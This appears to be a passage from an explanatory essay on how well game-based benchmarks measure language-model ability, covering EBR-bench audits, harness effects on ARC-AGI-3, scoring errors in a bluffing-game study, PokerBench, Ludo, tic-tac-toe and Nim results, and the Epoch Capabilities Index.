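Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine the original version. The auditors found no particular flaws in the game tasks. They concluded that the benchmark "may measure continual learning", but that its results were weaker because it failed to bring out the models' full ability. They also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch AI fixed on 27 August, after the human study had ended.

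Models could carry lessons forward only through their notes and the summaries, so the auditors suggested switching these off to measure their effect. Epoch AI considered that impractical because a single playthrough involves several compactions. It treats its short runs as a partial answer, since they keep the notes and summaries but give the model much less chance to benefit from them.

The auditors also observed that models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. They recommended making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and timing compactions to fit the stages of the game. Epoch AI declined because it regards organising notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability being tested.

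Epoch AI also rejected using one compaction method for all models. It found the idea compelling, but people would normally use each company's own method. Another recommendation was to give the models many more playthroughs. Epoch AI tried 18 but went back to fewer in September, because the extra playthroughs cost much more and made little difference.

Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most a model could learn. The flat scores in July could mean that models couldn't learn from practice, or only that they couldn't keep useful notes under these conditions. In informal experiments at launch, Epoch AI tried other harnesses, including the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, and saw no significant improvement. This makes the harness a less likely explanation for the early results but doesn't rule it out.

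### How much five runs can show

Long games are expensive, so each score depends on a small number of runs. Epoch AI used one to three runs per model at launch, at least ten from late July, and five for its larger experiments from September, when it added new settings. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 2 objectives from one run to the next. With five full runs and five short ones, the standard error of the learning gain is:

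√(2<sup>2</sup>/5 + 2<sup>2</sup>/5) ≈ 1.26

A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 objectives either way, so a gain of 2 could easily be luck, though a gain of 5 probably isn't. Ten runs of each kind would shrink the margin to about 1.8. The smaller gains reported in October are weaker evidence of learning than the gain of five, unless scores vary less than this example assumes.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

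The harness had a larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games with no instructions, so the model has to work out how each game works and what the goal is from its own moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who completed the same levels.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap in September.

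ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the standard harness differs from an adapted version called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it grows long. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

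| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% even with effort set to none, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gap probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Each of these 12 results cost between $17,000 and $50,000, so few outsiders could afford to repeat them.

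OpenAI had argued for such settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should include these features because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its own products.

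That is a strong argument if the aim is to choose a product, and Epoch AI kept each company's own compaction method for a similar reason. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard approach without company-specific settings made comparisons fair. With adapted harnesses, a difference between two models' scores may come partly from their companies' memory software.

It is a more serious problem if the harness contains its programmers' solution to the task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter manages memory in general and isn't written for particular games, so this objection applies much less to it.

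ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, but readers can easily confuse them. Its *Results* page lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column, although only the lower score comes from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol using scores from different harnesses.

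The harness can also change which model comes first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. ARC Prize's page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2.

### Mistakes in scoring simple games

Shorter games can also give misleading scores if the software records the wrong moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected the first release of their study, in which seven models played games of bluffing, cooperation and communication. The study had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which caused some models to return empty answers. The program that read the answers then filled in a fixed move without reporting an error. In one game, where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from the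 program rather than a model. The error also invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2.

In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other player's claim. The first release compared models with a theoretical target of 34% bluffing, but that target was based on different payoffs from those in the game. In the corrected solution, a player bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and is honest with anything higher, which means bluffing on two thirds of low numbers (1 to 3) and a third of all numbers.

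We can check this from the challenger's side. If both players follow the solution, any claim of 3 or more has a one in three chance of being a bluff. A challenge earns 4 points if the claim is a bluff and loses 2 if it is honest, so its average value is:

1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0

The challenger therefore can't gain by challenging such claims more or less often. A model that bluffed on two thirds of its low numbers matches the new target, but would have looked far too deceptive under the old one.

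Pechon-Elkins and Chun also reversed a finding about wording after they fixed an error in their analysis. Rewording the prompt left Claude Haiku's rate of bluffing near 59%, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%. Testing only one wording would therefore have misrepresented how the two models differ. A fixed question set can have a wrong answer key, but a game score also depends on payoffs, time limits and the program that reads the moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could find these errors and exclude the invalid moves because they had kept the transcripts.

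### Units from another game

Language models can bring in details from existing games even when researchers build new ones for a test. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGameBench, a set of three strategy games based on popular types but with altered designs, so that models couldn't rely on familiar strategies. In one, the player buys soldiers to stop attackers from crossing a field. Several models frequently wrote "peashooter", the name of a plant in the commercial game Plants vs. Zombies, although the instructions never mentioned it.

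Yuan and colleagues concluded that this undermined the benchmark, because a model might be repeating associations from its training data instead of planning under new rules. They redesigned the game to remove wording that might prompt those associations. The stray word is good evidence that the models connected the two games, but not that the connection raised their scores. It may have lowered them, because a peashooter isn't among the units a model can buy, and a model that breaks the rules forfeits the match.

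Allen and McDonald disguised the battery company to reduce this risk, and Epoch AI chose an obscure game. The learning gain in EBR-bench gives some further protection, because a model that already knew Earthborne Rangers from its training data would also do well in the short runs, and the subtraction would remove much of its advantage. But the gain becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that achieves 18 objectives without practice can gain at most three more.

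## Whether fixed tests predict results in play

A fixed test costs far less to run than a long game, so if its scores predicted results in play, examiners could often skip the game. When the test and the play involve the same game, the scores sometimes do predict results. Scores on a fixed set of poker decisions correctly ranked three versions of one model, and models that made more mistakes per move at tic-tac-toe also lost more games. The scores became misleading when an opponent played in ways the test had not covered. Across different tests, a general measure of ability separates strong models from weak ones well, but it does not reliably predict which of the best models will win.

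### Poker decisions and poker matches

In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five public ones, and bets in four rounds. Programs called solvers can calculate a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used solvers to write an answer key for 11,000 set situations. For each one, the model has to name an action and, if it bets or raises, the right amount.

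The researchers kept only situations in which the solver chose one action more than half the time. They also balanced the correct answers, because a player who always folded would be right almost 90% of the time in the situations that normally arise.

GPT-4 answered 54% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 26% before training on similar situations and 78% after. To test whether the scores predicted results in play, the researchers saved three versions of Llama during the training and had each pair play 50,000 hands against each other. The table gives winnings in big blinds, the game's minimum bet. Among people, winning 5 to 9 big blinds per 100 hands is exceptional.

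| Test scores of the two versions | Gap in score | Higher scorer's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 66% and 59% | 7 points | 35 big blinds |
| 78% and 66% | 12 points | 25 big blinds |
| 78% and 59% | 20 points | 51 big blinds |

The version with the higher test score won every match. This is a strong argument for the fixed test, because a developer can check a model's progress with 11,000 questions instead of 50,000 hands after every stage of training. The size of the score gap was a less reliable guide to winnings, since a 7-point lead earned more than a 12-point one. The three players were also the same model at different stages of training, and more training on similar questions would tend to improve both its score and its play.

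The test did worse when it compared two different models. The best version of Llama played GPT-4, which had scored 24 points lower, and lost by 22 big blinds per 100 hands. To save money, the researchers stopped this match after 1,000 hands. Suppose a player's winnings over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. The standard error over 1,000 hands, or ten such blocks, is then:

100 / √10 ≈ 32 big blinds per 100 hands

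A lead of 22 could therefore easily be luck. Over 50,000 hands, the standard error would be only about 4.5, so the matches between versions of Llama are much better evidence.

The record of the hands still suggests why Llama struggled. GPT-4 sometimes bet first after the public cards appeared, even though its opponent had made the last raise before them. Poker players call this a donk bet. Solvers rarely make it, so Llama had seen few examples in training. GPT-4 had 60 chances to do this, took 15 of them and won all 15 hands. It also bet or raised much more often than Llama, which folded too readily. Like the imitation learners that had seen only an expert's states, Llama had learned to respond to opponents who played well, and GPT-4 put it in situations it had rarely seen.

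Zhuang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show how a player closer to the perfect strategy can lose. The perfect strategy chooses each option a third of the time. A player who splits evenly between rock and scissors is closer to it than one who always chooses rock, but draws half the rounds against that player and loses the rest. PokerBench measures how closely a model follows the solver, while a match measures how it does against one particular opponent.

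### What a set position can test

The main advantage of a set position is that the examiner can choose exactly which decision to test. Jain and Kumar (2026) wrote 480 Ludo positions for *LUDOBENCH*. Ludo is a race game in which players roll a die to bring four pieces onto the board and move them home. Landing on an opponent's piece usually captures it and sends it back to the start. The positions cover 12 kinds of choice, such as whether to capture a piece or bring one of your own home.

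Six models, most of them small or older, chose the same move as a program that searches two moves ahead 40% to 46% of the time. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched it almost equally often (46% and 45%) but played in opposite ways. After rolling a six, DeepSeek brought out a new piece 88% of the time and Haiku only 5%. When they could either finish a piece or capture one, Haiku finished 88% of the time and DeepSeek never did.

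A win rate alone would not have revealed these habits. But we can't tell from the totals which model would win more games, and Jain and Kumar leave full games to future work. Some of the 12 kinds of choice may come up often in a real game and others rarely. A model's habits also affect which choices it gets later, since a model that seldom brings out new pieces will have fewer to choose between.

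The answer key is also imperfect. The search program that produced it won 59% of 200 games against a simpler program that looks only one step ahead, so it is the better player but far from perfect. Jain and Kumar therefore go too far in calling every disagreement with it a suboptimal choice.

Set positions also let researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same. Jain and Kumar showed the models identical boards with two histories, one neutral and one in which an opponent had just captured the model's piece. The history made no difference to the best move, but Qwen-Plus changed its choice in 33% of the pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%. In a full game, it would be hard to tell whether a model was reacting to the capture itself or responding reasonably to the new position.

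Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is a 100-question test that uses a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI kept the game's identity secret so that developers could not prepare for it. Its software plays random games up to the middle and keeps positions that have a single best move. The model submits one move for each position, and the software compares it with the answer key.

This makes marking simple, but it also selects unusual positions. A player in a real game doesn't know whether a decisive move exists, and often must choose among several reasonable moves whose effects appear much later. Positions from random games may also differ from those that competent players reach. Because the game is secret, outsiders can't check whether the puzzle scores predict wins in it.

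### Mistakes per move and games lost

Simple games allow a direct comparison between mistakes and results, because a computer can work out the best moves exactly. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had nine models play tic-tac-toe and Nim against opponents of different strengths. The best possible result against a perfect tic-tac-toe opponent is a draw. The table shows how the six weaker models did in 100 games each against such an opponent.

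| Model | Mistakes per 100 graded moves | Games lost or forfeited, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12.0 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.9 | 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.8 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.1 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4.4 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 1 |

The two columns rank the models identically, but they come from the same games, so the error rate did not predict the results in advance. The close match also follows from how the researchers counted mistakes. They graded a move only when some of the legal moves were worse than others. Once a model gives away the draw, the perfect opponent wins whatever the model does, so they graded none of its later moves.

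The figures imply about two graded moves per game, which is why the share of games lost is about twice the error rate. In a game with 20 graded moves, a model that gets 95% of moves right would get all 20 right in only 36% of games.

Connect Four is a much longer game, and even the stronger models did badly at it. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each play ten games against a program that chooses moves by simulating thousands of random continuations. The models lost all 30 games, making about ten moves per game on average. With perfect play, a game lasts 41 moves, counting both players. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost no games of tic-tac-toe, so its record there did not predict its losses at Connect Four. Rada and Lisý did not calculate error rates for Connect Four because the game has too many possible positions for them to work out the best moves easily.

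In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and the result depends on who takes the last object. From the starting piles that Rada and Lisý used, the second player can always win. Each model moved second in 50 of its 100 games, so it could win at most 50 against a perfect opponent. It could win more against the other two opponents, a simulation program that sometimes made mistakes and a player that moved at random.

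| Model | Mistakes per 100 graded moves, against the perfect opponent | Wins against the perfect opponent | Wins against the simulation program | Wins against random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.5 | 44 | 72 | 96 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0 | 47 | 84 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7 | 49 | 68 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0 | 50 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 50 | 98 | 100 |

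GPT-5 mini made fewer than one mistake per 100 graded moves, yet it lost 32 games to the simulation program and 12 to an opponent that moved at random. GPT-OSS made mistakes about three times as often but won more games against both. The error rates therefore did not predict which of these two models would win more often against imperfect opponents.

The error rate is misleading here because it covers only half of the games. A model that moves first against a perfect opponent will lose whatever it plays, so all its moves count as equally good and Rada and Lisý did not grade them. Against a weaker opponent, the same model can still win if it notices and exploits a mistake. Some moves in a lost position also make the opponent more likely to make a mistake, but an answer key based on perfect play scores them the same as any other move.

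GPT-5 mini may therefore have lost some games to the simulation program without making a mistake. Its losses to the random player are harder to explain that way, because a random player seldom makes several correct moves in a row.

A model can also forfeit more games against a weaker opponent. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS forfeited 8 games against the perfect opponent and 23 against the simulation program by making illegal or unreadable moves. Rada and Lisý suggest that the simulation program's mistakes led to positions that were rare in the model's training data.

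Error rates also depended on how the researchers described the game. In one disguised version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. Every position has an exact equivalent in the ordinary game, but GPT-OSS's error rate rose from 10% with the ordinary wording to 22% with the disguised one, while GPT-5 mini's fell from 8% to 3%. A test that used only the ordinary wording would have made the two models look almost equal.

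### Predicting one test from many others

Researchers have also tried to predict results on complex tasks by combining scores from many simpler tests. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They reported that scores on simpler tests could accurately predict how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents acting over several steps. This suggested that researchers could learn a good deal about how models perform on interactive tasks without running those tasks.

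A more recent approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, places models and tests on a single scale. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is:

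expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. ARC-AGI, an older puzzle test, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

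Epoch AI plots each model's score on EBR-bench, its board-game test of learning from practice, against the score the index predicts. It says models above the line do better at the game than expected from their general ability. Epoch AI gives no correlation or average error for the chart, so we can't say how accurate the predictions are overall.

The chart also doesn't test whether fixed questions can predict results in a game, because the index includes more than fixed questions. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index's 59 benchmarks include EBR-bench, Mystery Game Puzzles and tests of long interactive work, such as METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. A fair test would be to recalculate the index from fixed questions alone and check how well it predicts results in the game.

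A general index can miss how well a model plays a particular game. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A two-point lead gives little reason to expect Astra's frequent perfect scores on EBR-bench, which came from the powerful card it discovered.

Even without such surprises, small differences in the index are weak predictors of which model will win. Epoch AI allows actual scores to scatter around the expected ones, by an amount that varies between benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats this scatter as a limit on how precisely a benchmark can measure ability. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for each of two models, and the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI. A lead of two index points then raises the expected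 score by at most about 10 points. The scatter in the difference between the two scores is √(10<sup>2</sup> + 10<sup>2</sup>), or about 14 points, so the model with the higher index would score lower about one time in four. With WeirdML's gentler slope, this would happen about two times in five.

The prediction is much more reliable for models as far apart as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Their 20-point difference in the index can correspond to a difference of up to 78 percentage points on the steeper benchmark, far more than the scatter.

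### High correlation and poor prediction among the best

A correlation calculated over all models can therefore look impressive even if the fixed test can't rank the leaders. Suppose six models take a fixed test and then play a game:

| Model | Fixed test | Game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 88 | 85 |
| E | 90 | 75 |
| F | 92 | 65 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, because A, B and C are far behind the others on both. The fixed test is therefore a reliable way to avoid a bad model. Among the best three, D, E and F, however, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1, so choosing the one with the highest test score would mean choosing the worst player of the three.

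Real scores can show a similar pattern. In 2025 data from Epoch AI, models with an index of 130 or less solved at most 1% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter. So the index separated strong models from weak ones. But among models with an index between 143 and 147, the two with the lowest index, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, solved 17% and 20% of the problems, while the others, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10% to 12%.

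The same thing may have happened at the battery company, where exam scores and human votes stopped matching results among the newest models. Specialisation matters more once models are close in general ability. Lee reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 in the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 in a version limited to software engineering. A buyer who needs a model for programming would do better to consult the narrower index, although it draws on fewer benchmarks.

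Games might help by spreading the leading models' scores further apart. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive games distinguished between models better than standard question sets did. But a wide spread is useful only if it reflects the ability the examiner cares about. A harness that suits one company's models can also produce a large gap, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

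### From games to other tasks

Epoch AI chose a board game, Earthborne Rangers, partly because it considers learning a game a reasonable stand-in for learning a job. It argues that the core activity, working something out from scratch, is similar in both. That is plausible, but Epoch AI has not tested whether models that learn more from the game also learn more at work.

Skill at one game can be narrow. The trained version of Llama 3 8B beat GPT-4 by 24 points on poker questions, but that is no reason to prefer it for other tasks. A game result is better evidence of a model's general ability if the developer has not trained the model for that game.

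Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested language models on *lmgame-Bench*, a set of puzzle, platform and story games. Correlations with other benchmarks suggested that each game draws on a different mix of the abilities those benchmarks test separately. After the researchers trained a model by trial and error on a single game, it improved at games it had not practised and at planning tasks outside games.

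This is good evidence that practice at a game can teach a model something more general, but weaker evidence that game scores identify the best model for other work. Planning puzzles resemble games, so improvement on them may not extend to managing a company or writing software. Even if practice helps every model, the one with the highest game score may not be the most useful elsewhere.

Newer models tend to be better at both games and work, so a simple correlation between game scores and work results would not settle this. Researchers could instead use the general index to predict how well each model will do at Earthborne Rangers and on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, then check whether models that do better than predicted at the game also do better than predicted on the projects. If they do, the game measures something useful that the general index does not measure.
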